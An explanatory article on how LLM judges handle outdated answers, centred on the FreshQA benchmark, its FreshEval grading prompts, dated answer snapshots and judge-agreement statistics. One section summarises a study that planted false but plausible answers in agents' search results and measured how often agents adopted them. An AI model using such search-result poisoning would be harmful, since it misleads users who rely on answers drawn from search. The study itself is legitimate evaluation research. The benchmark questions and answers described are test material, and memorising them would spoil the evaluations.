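# Whether LLM judges can detect outdated answers, and how FreshQA tests this

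## What an outdated answer is and what a judge should do with it

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades answers, usually ones written by another language model. Developers use judges because human graders cannot keep up. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), expert annotators need substantial effort to check a few thousand outputs, which a deployed system can write in seconds. Many of the graded answers state facts, and some facts change. An answer is outdated, or stale, if it was correct at an earlier date but is not correct at the date the question is about. For example, the name of a head of government can be right one year and wrong the next, even though the sentence that gives it reads just as well.

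Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write the standard grading procedure as v = LLM(q, r, c). The judge receives a question q, a reference answer r, which the benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) counts as correct, and a candidate answer c, and returns a verdict v, usually "correct" or "incorrect". Grading guidelines define what counts as a match. The guideline in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) gives a candidate 1 if it matches the reference or is a valid alternative, such as another way of writing a name, and 0 otherwise. Graders for *Judging the Judges* (2024) had a set of accepted answers for each question. They were told to mark "December" incorrect when the reference was "December 20", and to allow extra information as long as it was not wrong. Neither guideline has a rule for an answer that used to be right.

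### A fact as a list of dated values

Writing such a rule requires the history of the fact. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) represents a changing fact as an entity and a relation (the United States, head of government) with a series of values. Each value is valid from a start date up to, but not including, an end date, and the intervals do not overlap. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the same structure from database practice, where the current value is the row with no end date.

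Write a(t) for the value of the fact at the as-of date t. The as-of date is the date the question is about; if the question says "current" or "latest", it is the day someone asks it. A candidate answer c can then get one of four labels:

- current, if c = a(t) and the reference answer has the same value;
- stale, if c differs from a(t) but was the value at some earlier date;
- never correct, if c was not the value at any date;
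- newer than the reference, if c = a(t) but that value took effect after the last check of the reference, which still has the predecessor.

The question "Who is the German chancellor?" is a convenient example because the government publishes the dates of each term. Its list, *Federal Chancellors since 1949*, gives Angela Merkel's term as 22 November 2005 to 8 December 2021, Olaf Scholz's as 8 December 2021 to 6 May 2025, and Friedrich Merz's as starting on 6 May 2025, with no end date. Karnitschnig (2026), in *Germany’s accidental chancellor*, still referred to Merz as the sitting chancellor on 29 November 2026. Lars Klingbeil, who became vice chancellor in May 2025, has never been chancellor, so he can serve as the plausible wrong answer.

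| Candidate answer | Asked 1 March 2025, reference Scholz | Asked 29 November 2026, reference Merz | Asked 29 November 2026, reference still Scholz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel | stale | stale | stale |
| Scholz | current | stale | stale, but matches the reference |
| Merz | not yet in office | current | newer than the reference |
| Klingbeil | never correct | never correct | never correct |

An answer from March 2025 that names Merz as Germany's chancellor doesn't quite fit any of the four labels. A grader that day would have called it never correct, but a grader reading the same transcript now knows that he took office two months later. The answer is wrong in either case, so a binary grader can simply mark it wrong.

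The start and end dates of the intervals also need care. On 6 May 2025 Merz fell six votes short in the first ballot of the Bundestag, the German parliament, and won the second with 325 votes, as the news agency dpa reported in *Friedrich Merz is German Chancellor* (2025), so the right answer changed that day. The official list has no chancellor from 7 to 16 May 1974, between Willy Brandt and Helmut Schmidt. Elbadry and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping only questions about years in which one holder was in office throughout, which rules out "Who was the chancellor in 2025?"

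An outdated answer can also become correct again. The series *Succession* won the Emmy for outstanding drama in 2020, and it had won again by the time Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, introduced FreshQA, a benchmark whose reference answers they update. A model trained in 2021 could therefore be right about the latest winner by luck. Whether an answer is outdated depends on the date, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

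The label "never correct" requires the most evidence of the four. One row of the history is enough to show that Scholz was once the right answer, but a grader needs every row to show that Klingbeil never was. When the fact has changed since the model's training, Elbadry and colleagues call an answer that matches no recorded holder a confabulation, but they warn that the history may be incomplete or that their matching may have missed an alias.

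A question can also specify a date. The right answer to "Who was the German chancellor in June 2020?" is Merkel, whenever someone asks, and a judge that treats an old name as a sign of an old answer will wrongly reject it. An answer can specify a date too, as in "As of early 2024, the chancellor is Olaf Scholz." That statement is true, but it is outdated as a reply to someone asking in November 2026, though more honest than the name alone. The stricter of FreshQA's two grading modes accepts this kind of disclaimer only if the fact has evidently not changed. Qualifications can also mislead a judge into ignoring a correct answer. *LazyMem* (2026), a study of long-term memory for AI agents, reports that this happened when remarks such as "no exact date is given" came right after the answer.

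### Four dates

Suppose someone asks a model the chancellor question on 29 November 2026 (the as-of date). The benchmark's reference answer was last checked in March 2025 (the reference date), the judge's training data ends in mid-2024 (its knowledge cutoff), and the grading takes place a month after the question (the day of grading). Only the as-of date determines which answer is right. The reference date affects whether the reference can be relied on, and the cutoff affects what the judge can remember. The day of grading should not affect the verdict. If Germany had got a new chancellor in the intervening month, Merz would still be the right answer to the November question. But a judge that knows only today's date may well mistake it for the as-of date.

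A prompt can prevent this. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) includes one for checking synthetic documents that are supposed to support a wrong answer. Under this prompt, the checking model must interpret relative dates from a given reference year, respect any date in the question, and reject a claim that becomes an answer only in a later year.

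How quickly a reference goes out of date depends on the question. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts questions into twelve classes by the expected time until the answer changes, from within an hour to never. Some questions move between classes. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change hourly during the Games but not between them. A judge can therefore use a reference from last spring for some questions but not for others.

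The knowledge cutoff is the least certain of the four dates. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and finding the dates at which answer quality dropped. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, but the developer had declared July 2024 and the model, when asked, gave September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, which suggests that its training data only partly covered a long period. A judge told to "rely on your own knowledge for anything before your cutoff" may therefore apply a date that is wrong by years.

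### When comparing answers is enough

A judge that has a current reference and gives a binary verdict doesn't need to know whether a wrong answer was once right. If the reference is "Merz", the judge only has to decide whether the candidate answer names the same man. Merkel, Scholz and Klingbeil all fail because they don't match the reference, even though Merkel and Scholz were once correct. The benchmark's makers already accounted for changes over time when they checked that the reference was current.

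In LLMLagBench, Pęzik and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3-0324 as the judge. That model's own scores dropped for events after September 2023 and again after July 2024, yet it graded answers about events up to 2025. Its ratings still agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a subset of 500 questions. The judge rated factual accuracy, relevance and faithfulness to the reference answer, but only faithfulness counted toward the benchmark's scores.

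Without a reference, a judge can rely only on what it learned in training. Kumar and colleagues argue that if two cases look the same in the material a judge is shown, even a very capable judge cannot tell them apart from that material. They tested this on contradictions between a text and its source. On one corpus, three judges that saw only the text scored between 0.565 and 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, and the same three scored between 0.775 and 0.795 when they also saw the source. These tests did not involve dates, but outdated answers seem to be an especially clear case, since nothing in the words "Olaf Scholz" shows whether his term has ended. An outdated reference is worse than none in one respect, because it supports the outdated answer.

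An answer can match a current reference and still include an outdated side claim. "The chancellor is Friedrich Merz, and his vice chancellor is Robert Habeck" gets the main answer right, but Habeck left that post with Scholz. A reference that gives only Merz's name doesn't help a judge check the claim about Habeck. Kim and colleagues checked the dates in models' explanations as well as their answers, and found wrong time references beside correct answers at an average rate of 21.7%. One model named the king of Sweden correctly but made up the year his reign began.

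Finally, time matters if the grader wants to know what kind of error a model made. A developer might fix a stale answer by giving the model a search tool or newer documents, but an invented answer needs a different fix. A reference that holds only the current value is not enough to tell the two apart. If the benchmark also supplies the old value, the judge can again compare the answer with the references. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), a study of outdated documents that override a model's correct answers, uses this method. Each item has a fixed pair of references, and the judge labels each answer timely, superseded or unclear.

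### Follow the reference or correct it

Lee and colleagues argue that a judge should follow its reference answer even when the reference seems out of date. If a protocol defines correctness as agreement with the reference, they say, a judge that relies on its memory instead is no longer carrying out the evaluation. Some datasets contain deliberately false reference answers, and facts change after a judge's training, so a conflict with the judge's memory does not prove that the reference is a mistake. In their experiments, judges often rejected candidate answers that plainly matched the reference.

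A judge that follows the benchmark's outdated answer passes Scholz and fails Merz, as the last column of the chancellor table shows. These errors do not cancel out, because they penalise a model that is more up to date than the benchmark and reward one that is equally outdated. They could therefore reverse the ranking of the two models. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examines this problem by comparing benchmark answers and model answers with current facts from the web.

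The alternative is for the judge to correct a reference it has reason to think is old. This helps only if the judge's information is more recent than the reference. A judge with data up to 2026 can correct a reference from March 2025, but one whose data ends in 2024, given the same instruction, will change Merz to Scholz and mark every right answer wrong. Models report their own cutoffs poorly, so a judge working from memory is poorly placed to tell whether its information is newer than the reference. Two laboratories with different judges would also, in effect, be using different answer keys, and nobody could tell from the scores which questions were affected. If judges leave the reference alone, someone can replace an outdated answer in one place and run the grading again.

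For a benchmark with regular updates, following the reference therefore looks like the better default. The case for correcting it is much stronger if the judge has dated evidence that is newer than the reference. A benchmark can also use a judge's doubts without letting them decide the score. The workflow in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) sends disagreements to human reviewers, on the assumption that the label, the guideline or the judge may be wrong. It also keeps reference labels under version control and audits them repeatedly. This takes reviewers' time, but references do contain errors, whether or not they are outdated. When the annotators for LazyMem checked a judge's verdicts on LoCoMo, a benchmark for memory of long conversations, they found 19 questions with wrong reference answers, some because of an incorrect date.

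### Measures

Two numbers most directly describe how a judge handles outdated answers. The catch rate is the share of outdated answers that it marks as outdated or wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it marks as outdated or wrong. Both are needed, because a judge that fails every answer catches all the outdated ones. Balanced accuracy combines them by averaging the catch rate with the share of correct answers that the judge doesn't flag.

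Agreement is simply the percentage of verdicts on which judge and human coincide. It is easy to read and can hide a good deal. On LoCoMo the judge in *LazyMem* agreed with the human majority on 3,474 of 3,768 verdicts, or 92.2%. Of the 294 disagreements, 293 were correct answers that the judge had failed. (LazyMem calls these false negatives. In a study that treats an error as the thing to be detected, the same mistake is a false positive.)

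Macro F1 and Cohen's kappa both correct for good answers usually outnumbering bad ones. The F1 score for a class is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right, and recall R is the share of the class that the judge identifies. Macro F1 averages the scores for correct and incorrect answers, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one. Kappa is (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected if each grader kept its own overall proportions of verdicts but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

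Suppose two judges grade the same 100 answers, of which 90 are correct and 10 are outdated. The first judge passes everything and so grades 90 answers correctly, one more than the second, which catches 8 of the outdated answers but wrongly fails 9 of the correct ones.

| Measure | Judge that passes everything | Judge that catches 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stale answers caught | 0% | 80% |
| False alarms | 0% | 10% |
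| Agreement | 90% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.53 |

By agreement alone, the useless judge wins.

Human labels are an imperfect standard for all of these figures. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, two doctoral students labelled 200 answers as timely, superseded or unclear and agreed on 76.0% of them, a kappa of 0.621. After a further round settled their 48 disagreements, the automatic judge matched the final labels on 92.5% of the answers, with a macro F1 of 0.894. Agreement can also vary with the date a question is about. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a legal expert scored 192 model answers to questions about statutes at particular dates. The kappa between judge and expert was highest, at 0.821, for amendments after the models' cutoff, and lowest, at 0.696, for questions about the law as it stood before an amendment.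 The sample had only 48 questions, spread over several types, so the difference may not mean much, but agreement was lowest on the questions for which the older answer is correct.

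## How FreshQA and its FreshEval grader treat outdated answers

FreshQA handles outdated answers mainly by having its maintainers update the accepted answers as facts change. A judge compares each response with the latest list, so an outdated answer should fail because it doesn't match. Responses are harder to judge when they give the right answer but add a disclaimer about its date or an outdated detail.

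### The questions

To build the benchmark, Vu and colleagues recruited language-processing researchers, some of them from their own team, and freelancers whom they paid $2 per example. The writers produced questions that someone might plausibly type into a search engine. The published set has 600 of them, 500 for testing and 100 for development, and a further 15 serve as examples in prompts. At first the 600 divided equally among four types:

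- never-changing, where the answer almost never changes ("Who founded Amazon?");
- slow-changing, where it typically changes over several years ("How many vehicle models does Tesla offer?");
- fast-changing, where it typically changes within a year or less ("Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently?");
- false-premise, where the question assumes something untrue and the response has to say so ("When did the UK adopt the Euro?").

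Some questions need more than one step. To say which country the Wimbledon women's champion plays for, a model must first identify the champion. A model that identifies last year's champion instead can still give the right country if the new champion plays for the same one.

Each question comes with the year its answer last changed, a supporting web page, an expected date for its next review, and a list of accepted answers, which covers such things as different names for the same person. To keep updates manageable, Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, which rules out asking for a share price. Their examples do include "Is Tesla's stock price above $200 a share?", whose answer can stay the same for months even though the price changes every minute.

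The four question types describe how quickly an answer tends to change, but they don't reliably predict which questions will get outdated answers. For example, one never-changing question asks whether Virginia Woolf's novel about the Ramsay family has entered the public domain in the United States. The accepted answer is yes, because *To the Lighthouse* entered the public domain there in 2023. A model with older training data may well answer no, which was correct until the end of 2022 and is now outdated, even though the correct answer will presumably never change again.

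A question's premise can also become false over time. "How much longer will Brittney Griner spend in the Russian prison?" was a reasonable question for most of 2022, until the American basketball player was released that December. A model that answers with the prison time she had left is relying on an outdated fact, although FreshQA classifies the question as having a false premise. Questions can also move out of this category. Vu and colleagues note that a question about the length of Elon Musk's current marriage, which had a false premise when they wrote, would become fast-changing if he married again.

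### Dated snapshots

Vu and colleagues promised to update the answers weekly but acknowledged that some may become outdated between updates. They advise researchers to use the latest version and to run their evaluation as soon as possible after its release. Each version is a separate spreadsheet with a date in its name, so older answers remain available.

A May 2025 copy of FreshQA's project page, held by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, lists 54 snapshots between 26 February 2024 and 6 May 2025. That is about 62 weeks, so the maintainers came fairly close to their weekly schedule. The longest gap ran from 18 December 2024 to 3 February 2025. The United States changed presidents during that gap, so anyone who used the newest version in late January had reference answers from before the inauguration.

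The last snapshot on that list is dated 6 May 2025, the day the Bundestag elected Merz chancellor. One of FreshQA's slow-changing questions is "Who is the current German chancellor?", according to the documentation for NVIDIA's *FreshQA Evaluator*. The repository's last recorded change was at 04:07 UTC that day, before the vote, so unless someone edited the spreadsheet afterwards, the snapshot had Scholz as the accepted answer. The next update was due on 13 May. A researcher who followed the advice to use the newest version on 7 May would then have failed any model that answered Merz.

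The evidence for later versions comes from studies that name the snapshot they used. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), which compares how well models' confidence matches their accuracy, used the version of 7 October 2025. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, used the version of 21 April 2026, the latest that can be documented. It is unclear whether the maintainers have released another since.

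An old snapshot does not necessarily spoil an evaluation, because a model without search whose training data ends before the snapshot can hardly know anything newer than the reference answers. A model with search can find newer information, so an evaluator has to prevent a mismatch between that information and the reference answers. Yang and colleagues did this by fixing the accepted answers, the date in the agents' instructions, and the search engine's cutoff to 21 April 2026, which made the as-of date and the reference date the same.

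### How FreshEval grades a response

Vu and colleagues used human graders for their 2023 scores, which took more than 50,000 judgments. They developed the FreshEval judge so that others could avoid this work. It consists of a prompt and a general-purpose language model, for which they recommend gpt-4-1106-preview, a November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.

1. It reads an instruction that sets out the grading rules. Relaxed and Strict have separate prompts, which worked better than a combined one.
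2. It reads a series of worked examples, each with a question, accepted answers, a response, a short comment and a verdict.
3. It receives a new question, the list of accepted answers, and the response to grade.
4. It writes a comment on whether the response is correct and why.
5. It gives a verdict, "correct" or "incorrect".

This is the procedure v = LLM(q, r, c) from the previous section, with a list of accepted answers in place of a single reference r. The judge writes its comment before its verdict, so it has to compare the answers first. A person can also check the comment later.

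The prompts that Vu and colleagues printed have no separate field for a date. They include neither the as-of date nor the day on which someone last checked the accepted answers. They also omit the year of the last change, which is in the dataset. The Strict prompt has a date in one worked example, where a sample response about the world's oldest person begins "As of today", followed by a placeholder for the current date. The prompt may therefore include the day of grading, but only in a sample answer to a different question.

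The missing date hardly matters for a stale main answer, since the judge only has to compare names. It matters more if someone grades stored responses months later. A response from March 2025 that names Scholz was correct when the model gave it, but a judge with a 2026 snapshot will mark it wrong, and nothing in the prompt would reveal the mistake. The evaluator has to pair each batch of responses with the snapshot from when they were generated.

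### Outdated material under Relaxed and Strict

Both FreshEval modes require a correct main answer, stated with confidence or at least obvious from the response. Relaxed mode otherwise permits hallucinations, badly formed text and outdated information. In Strict mode, a response with any of these gets no credit, however minor the error. The Strict judge may accept a warning that information might be outdated "only if it is evident that the knowledge has not changed", for instance from common sense.

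In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked how many member nations the United Nations has and replied that there were 193 as of its knowledge cutoff in September 2021. The accepted answer is 193, so the response passes under Relaxed grading. It fails under Strict grading because it doesn't tell the reader whether the number is still correct.

Another model used the same disclaimer when it named Ali Daei, the Iranian footballer, as the first player to score 100 international goals. This response passes in both modes because no later player can become the first, so the answer is still true.

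The third example is a false-premise question: "Which cryptocurrency has a higher market cap than Bitcoin?" The accepted answer is that none does. The response gave the same answer as of September 2021, warned that rankings can change, and recommended a website with current figures. FreshEval failed the response under Strict, commenting that it relied on outdated information without confirming it was still accurate. This seems right under the rule, since market values change.

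FreshEval's comment on a similar response is less convincing. The response stated that Elon Musk had not bought the games company Activision Blizzard as of September 2021, and that the model could not account for later events. FreshEval accepted this as a rebuttal of the false premise but failed the response for including "unnecessary information about a knowledge cutoff date". The Strict rule concerns whether the fact has evidently stayed the same, which the comment doesn't address. The verdict is defensible, but the reason given for it would also fail the Ali Daei response.

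Some outdated details make a response fail even in Relaxed mode. The correct reply to a question about when Lionel Messi won his second World Cup is that he has won only one. A model rejected the premise but added that he had never won a World Cup, which was true until December 2022. The response gets no credit in either mode, because the added claim misleads the reader about the answer itself.

Applied to the chancellor question on 29 November 2026, with Merz as the accepted answer, the rules give these verdicts:

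| Response | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Friedrich Merz | correct | correct |
| Olaf Scholz | incorrect | incorrect |
| As of early 2024, Olaf Scholz | incorrect | incorrect |
| As of June 2025, Friedrich Merz | correct | incorrect |
| Friedrich Merz, with Robert Habeck as vice chancellor | correct | incorrect |

The fourth response names the right man, so failing it is a false alarm as defined in the previous section, though the Strict rule fails it by design. One argument for the rule is that someone who wants to know today's chancellor still has to look him up after reading that answer. But a model that guesses Merz without a disclaimer passes, even if its information is just as old.

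This affected the 2023 scores, which are now only of historical interest. On slow-changing questions, GPT-4 scored 35.2% under Relaxed and 4.0% under Strict. Flan-PaLM, an older Google model that gave short, direct answers, scored 24.8% in both modes, so Strict reversed their order. Vu and colleagues attribute GPT-4's drop mostly to refusals and to outdated answers with a cutoff disclaimer. But refusals fail in both modes, so they can't explain much of the difference. Most of it probably came from responses that were right and said how old their information was.

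To fail the last response in the table, the judge needs training data showing that Habeck is no longer vice chancellor. Habeck left office in May 2025, so a model from November 2023 has no such data. Strict mode forbids outdated details, but its judge may have to rely on training data that is itself out of date to detect them.

### Agreement with human graders

To test FreshEval, Vu and colleagues randomly sampled 100 responses from different models, half to questions with a valid premise and half to questions with a false premise. Two authors graded each response in both modes. FreshEval's ratings matched theirs on average 96.5% of the time in Relaxed mode and 96% in Strict mode. Each percentage below covers 50 responses.

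| Graders compared | Relaxed, valid premise | Relaxed, false premise | Strict, valid premise | Strict, false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 and rater 2 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| FreshEval and rater 1 | 98% | 96% | 100% | 94% |
| FreshEval and rater 2 | 96% | 96% | 100% | 90% |

FreshEval agreed with the two human raters nearly as well as they agreed with each other. All the disagreements under Strict concerned false-premise questions, and the human raters also disagreed on four of those. Disclaimers may have been the cause, since people can differ on whether it is "evident" that a fact has stayed the same, but the paper doesn't break the disagreements down by cause.

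These figures don't show how many stale answers FreshEval catches. Suppose that 90 of 100 responses are correct and 10 are stale, and that a judge marks 5 of the stale ones as correct but makes no other mistakes. It would agree with a perfect human grader 95% of the time, about the same as FreshEval's agreement rate, while catching only 50% of the stale answers. Cohen's kappa would be 0.64, a better sign that the judge is missing errors.

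In the table, FreshEval's Strict verdicts matched both raters' on all 50 valid-premise responses, so it didn't pass any stale answer in that sample that the raters failed. But the paper gives no separate rate for stale answers and doesn't report how many the sample contained. Many of the 50 responses were probably wrong, given how poorly the models of 2023 did, but the wrong ones would have included made-up answers and refusals too. Even if FreshEval marked every stale answer wrong, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level if 10 of the responses were stale, or about 6% if all 50 were.

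Real data from a more recent judge show the same gap between overall agreement and detection rate. Yang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, to decide whether an agent's final response had adopted a wrong answer that the researchers had planted in its search results. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 197 of 200 responses (98.5%). All three errors were misses, so it detected only 28 of the 31 responses that had adopted the planted answer (90.3%).

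Vu and colleagues also tried giving FreshEval search results for each question, but this did not improve its agreement with the human raters. The judge already had the current answer, so search results could add little on the main point, and the finding does not show that evidence is useless to a judge. If the published figures are from the version without search results, agreement on valid-premise responses under Strict was already perfect. The searches were also about the question, and a judge would need results about the vice chancellor to catch the claim about Habeck.

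The paper concludes that FreshEval can replace human evaluation on FreshQA. The same team is more cautious on the project's page, where they say human evaluators notice hallucinations more reliably than automated metrics and offer FreshEval to researchers who find human evaluation too difficult. The more cautious position fits the evidence better, at least for Strict mode, because a hundred responses are enough to show that the judge usually follows the rules but too few to measure its errors on one kind of answer.

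### FreshEval in current use

Researchers still use FreshEval, but often with a different model as the judge. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which proposes a way to make models' text more factual, used the official prompts for both modes with GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, as the judge. NVIDIA's evaluator, part of a toolkit for building AI agents, uses GPT-4o by default but lets the user choose another model. The agreement figures of 96% and 96.5% may not hold for these judges. Weaker judges have done worse on FreshQA, even with the current answer in the prompt.

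NVIDIA implements only the Relaxed mode. Its evaluator will fail "Olaf Scholz" but will, by design, pass "Friedrich Merz, with Robert Habeck as vice chancellor". A high score therefore shows that a system's main answers match the accepted ones, but its explanations could still contain outdated claims. This may be enough for a developer testing a search tool, but someone who publishes the system's full responses would need the Strict mode or a separate check of the secondary claims.

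The evaluator reads a spreadsheet with a column for the question, ten columns for accepted answers, and an optional column that separates test from development questions. The documentation lists no column for the snapshot's date, so users must track it themselves. The judge outputs TRUE or FALSE with an explanation for each question, and the tool then reports accuracy by question type.

Some of the sample questions in NVIDIA's documentation are out of date, as are their answers. One asks which country President Joe Biden has visited most "during his presidency so far". His presidency ended in January 2025, so the answer can no longer change, yet the documentation still lists the question as slow-changing. Updating the accepted answer would not help, because the question's wording assumes he is still in office.

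### What a single mark leaves out

In both modes, FreshQA grades a response as correct or incorrect, with no separate label for outdated answers. When a question asks who holds an office, an incorrect response may name a former office-holder, name someone who never held the office, or decline to answer. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 refused to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions and ChatGPT refused 16%. Both scored below 15% on these questions, so their accuracy alone would not show that they failed in different ways.

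Another difficulty is that FreshEval's measure of hallucination includes outdated details as well as invented ones. Vu and colleagues describe Strict as the mode that permits no hallucination, and treat the difference between a model's two scores as a measure of how much it hallucinates. In *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that an answer that agrees with the model's training data and is wrong only because the world has changed should count as a factual error but not as a hallucination. Their example is a model with a September 2023 cutoff that gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, after the Paris Games.

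Under this definition, the gap between Relaxed and Strict scores overstates hallucination in models with old training data. GPT-4's drop from 35.2% to 4.0% on slow-changing questions would mostly measure how often it mentioned its cutoff. Bang and colleagues note that declining to answer keeps a model from inventing facts but does not give it the missing knowledge.

FreshQA also can't distinguish current knowledge from an old answer that has become correct again. For example, *Succession* won at the Emmys both before and after *The Crown* won in 2021. A model whose training data ended in 2020 could therefore get credit in 2023 for naming *Succession* as the latest winner, while a model whose data ended a year later would fail by naming *The Crown*. This is a problem only if someone treats FreshQA accuracy as a measure of how recent a model's knowledge is.

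### A test from two snapshots

Unlike FreshQA's verdicts, its dated snapshots provide answers that were correct on one date and not on another. If an answer accepted in an older snapshot differs in meaning from every answer accepted for the same question in a newer one, it is probably stale at the later date. An experimenter can give the judge the question, the newer list of accepted answers and the old answer. The judge should fail the old answer, and its catch rate is the share of such answers it fails.

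Some answers changed between the two versions of Vu and colleagues' paper. The 2023 preprint gives the number of Tesla's vehicle models as five and Brad Pitt's most recent film as *Babylon*. The 2024 conference version gives six models, adding the Cybertruck, and *IF* as the film. A judge with the 2024 answers should therefore reject "five" and *Babylon*. "Five" might be harder to catch if the response also lists the five models, because every name listed is right.

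Comparing the lists automatically would not be enough, for several reasons:

- The maintainers may have corrected an error, in which case the old answer was never right. The recorded year of the last change helps here, but someone still has to check a dated source.
- A new list may simply contain a different spelling or a more precise number.
- An answer may have changed and changed back between the two snapshots, as with *Succession*. It is then correct at the later date and must not count as stale.
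- A question may have acquired a false premise, so that the right response is now a rebuttal and not a new name.

To measure false alarms, the test also needs answers that the judge should pass, such as current answers worded differently from those on the list, or correct answers to questions whose answers have not changed. Each stale answer could also be paired with a plausible answer that was never correct, such as Klingbeil for Scholz. If a judge passed more of the stale answers than of the never-correct ones, it would probably be because it had learned the stale answers as true in training.

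Nobody appears to have published this test with FreshQA's snapshots. Yang and colleagues ran a similar one, but they tested the models that answer questions rather than the judge. They took 432 questions from the April 2026 snapshot, removed 14 with yes-or-no answers, and chose a real but wrong alternative answer for each of the remaining 418. The alternatives came from earlier FreshQA answers or from other values that a reader could easily confuse with the right one. Their example for the chancellor question is Scholz. Another language model then rewrote the search results to support the alternative.

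Across 14 models, agents adopted these answers 68.0% of the time when they appeared in the search results. They adopted invented names and implausible numbers only 36.9% of the time. Even when a model had answered correctly without search, it switched to the planted answer in 56.4% of cases. So although models can search the web in 2026, judges seem likely to keep seeing stale answers as long as outdated pages turn up in the results. However, the study has no separate rate for answers that were once correct, and its alternatives also include mix-ups such as Albert II, a monkey, for Laika, the first animal to orbit the Earth.

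Outside FreshQA, a published experiment submitted old answers to a judge that had newer ones. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of financial questions, such as the latest closing price of a share, which is the kind of fact that FreshQA excludes. A small program for each question updates the reference answer every day from a financial data service. The answers to 76 of 109 questions changed at least once between 14 and 16 September 2026.

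The researchers then submitted each day's answers as if a model had given them on a later day. Answers that had not changed passed automatically. For the rest, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the old value with the new one. It rejected 66 of 67 changed values from the first day to the second and 68 of 69 from the second to the third, or almost 99% overall. The one acceptance in each comparison may be correct, because the grading rule allows small numerical differences, which can include a slight change in price.

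Four of the answers from 14 September failed on the 15th and passed again on the 16th. In one case, the daily change in a share price, rounded to two decimals, went from −0.01 to 0.01 Hong Kong dollars and back to −0.01. The *Succession* answer also became wrong and then right again, but over several years.

Wang and colleagues studied how long a copied answer stays valid, and their experiment has gaps as a test of the judge. They never gave the judge the unchanged answers, so its false alarm rate is unknown. Of the 109 reference answers, 106 were numbers, and the judge received only a value, with no explanation to distract it. It was also unlikely to have memorized the previous day's price of a Hong Kong share. Scholz is a harder case, because a judge's training data may include thousands of documents that call him the chancellor.

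## Judges that pass an outdated answer with the current one in front of them

The judge in LiveSearch compared two bare values and caught almost every outdated one. Judges that graded ordinary responses to FreshQA questions did much worse. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) gave five judges the accepted answer to each question, and they still passed about a third of the wrong responses, including at least one that was plainly outdated. *CLEV* (Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad, December 2025) presents the same method under a new name.

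### Five models as candidates and judges

Badshah and Sajjad drew 300 questions at random from each of five question sets, including FreshQA and HotpotQA. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5-turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B answered the questions and then graded all the answers, including their own, so each judge had 1,500 FreshQA responses to grade. HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia and asks questions that take several steps to answer, such as which other comic book the writer of *Crossed* wrote. It is a useful comparison because its facts are older.

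The judge's short prompt told the model to act as an impartial judge, compare the proposed answer with the reference answer, choose True or False, and briefly explain the choice. If a question had several accepted answers, the prompt listed them all. It had no worked examples and no rules for outdated details or false premises. The judge gave its decision before its explanation.

Three graduate students in language processing marked the same responses, and their majority mark was taken as correct. Their instructions were longer than the judges'. They had to fail a partial answer that left out something essential, and they could accept extra context if it introduced no errors. They could look things up online but marked mainly against the reference. On FreshQA they agreed on 97.0% to 99.3% of the responses, depending on which model had written them.

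### Scores on FreshQA

DAFE reports macro F1 for each judge and candidate. It also reports the share of responses that the students passed and the share that each judge passed. Together these figures fix the number of errors of each kind. Write h for the students' share, j for the judge's share, s for h + j, and M for macro F1. The share of responses that both passed is then

s[M(2 − s) + s − 1] / 2.

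For example, the students passed 253 of DeepSeek-V3's 300 responses. DeepSeek-V3, grading its own responses, passed 254, with a macro F1 of 0.714. The formula gives 231 responses that both passed, so the judge passed about half of the wrong responses (23 of 47) and failed 22 of the 253 right ones, although its total differed from the students' by only one.

The table gives each judge's lowest and highest macro F1 across candidates. It also gives error rates, calculated this way, for all 1,500 FreshQA responses. The HotpotQA scores leave out DeepSeek-V3's responses.

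| Judge | Macro F1, HotpotQA | Macro F1, FreshQA | Wrong FreshQA responses passed | Right FreshQA responses failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.903–0.960 | 0.659–0.801 | 30% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.939–0.977 | 0.665–0.835 | 22% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.949–0.987 | 0.715–0.824 | 35% | 9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.910–0.947 | 0.614–0.818 | 33% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.916–0.970 | 0.703–0.746 | 40% | 12% |

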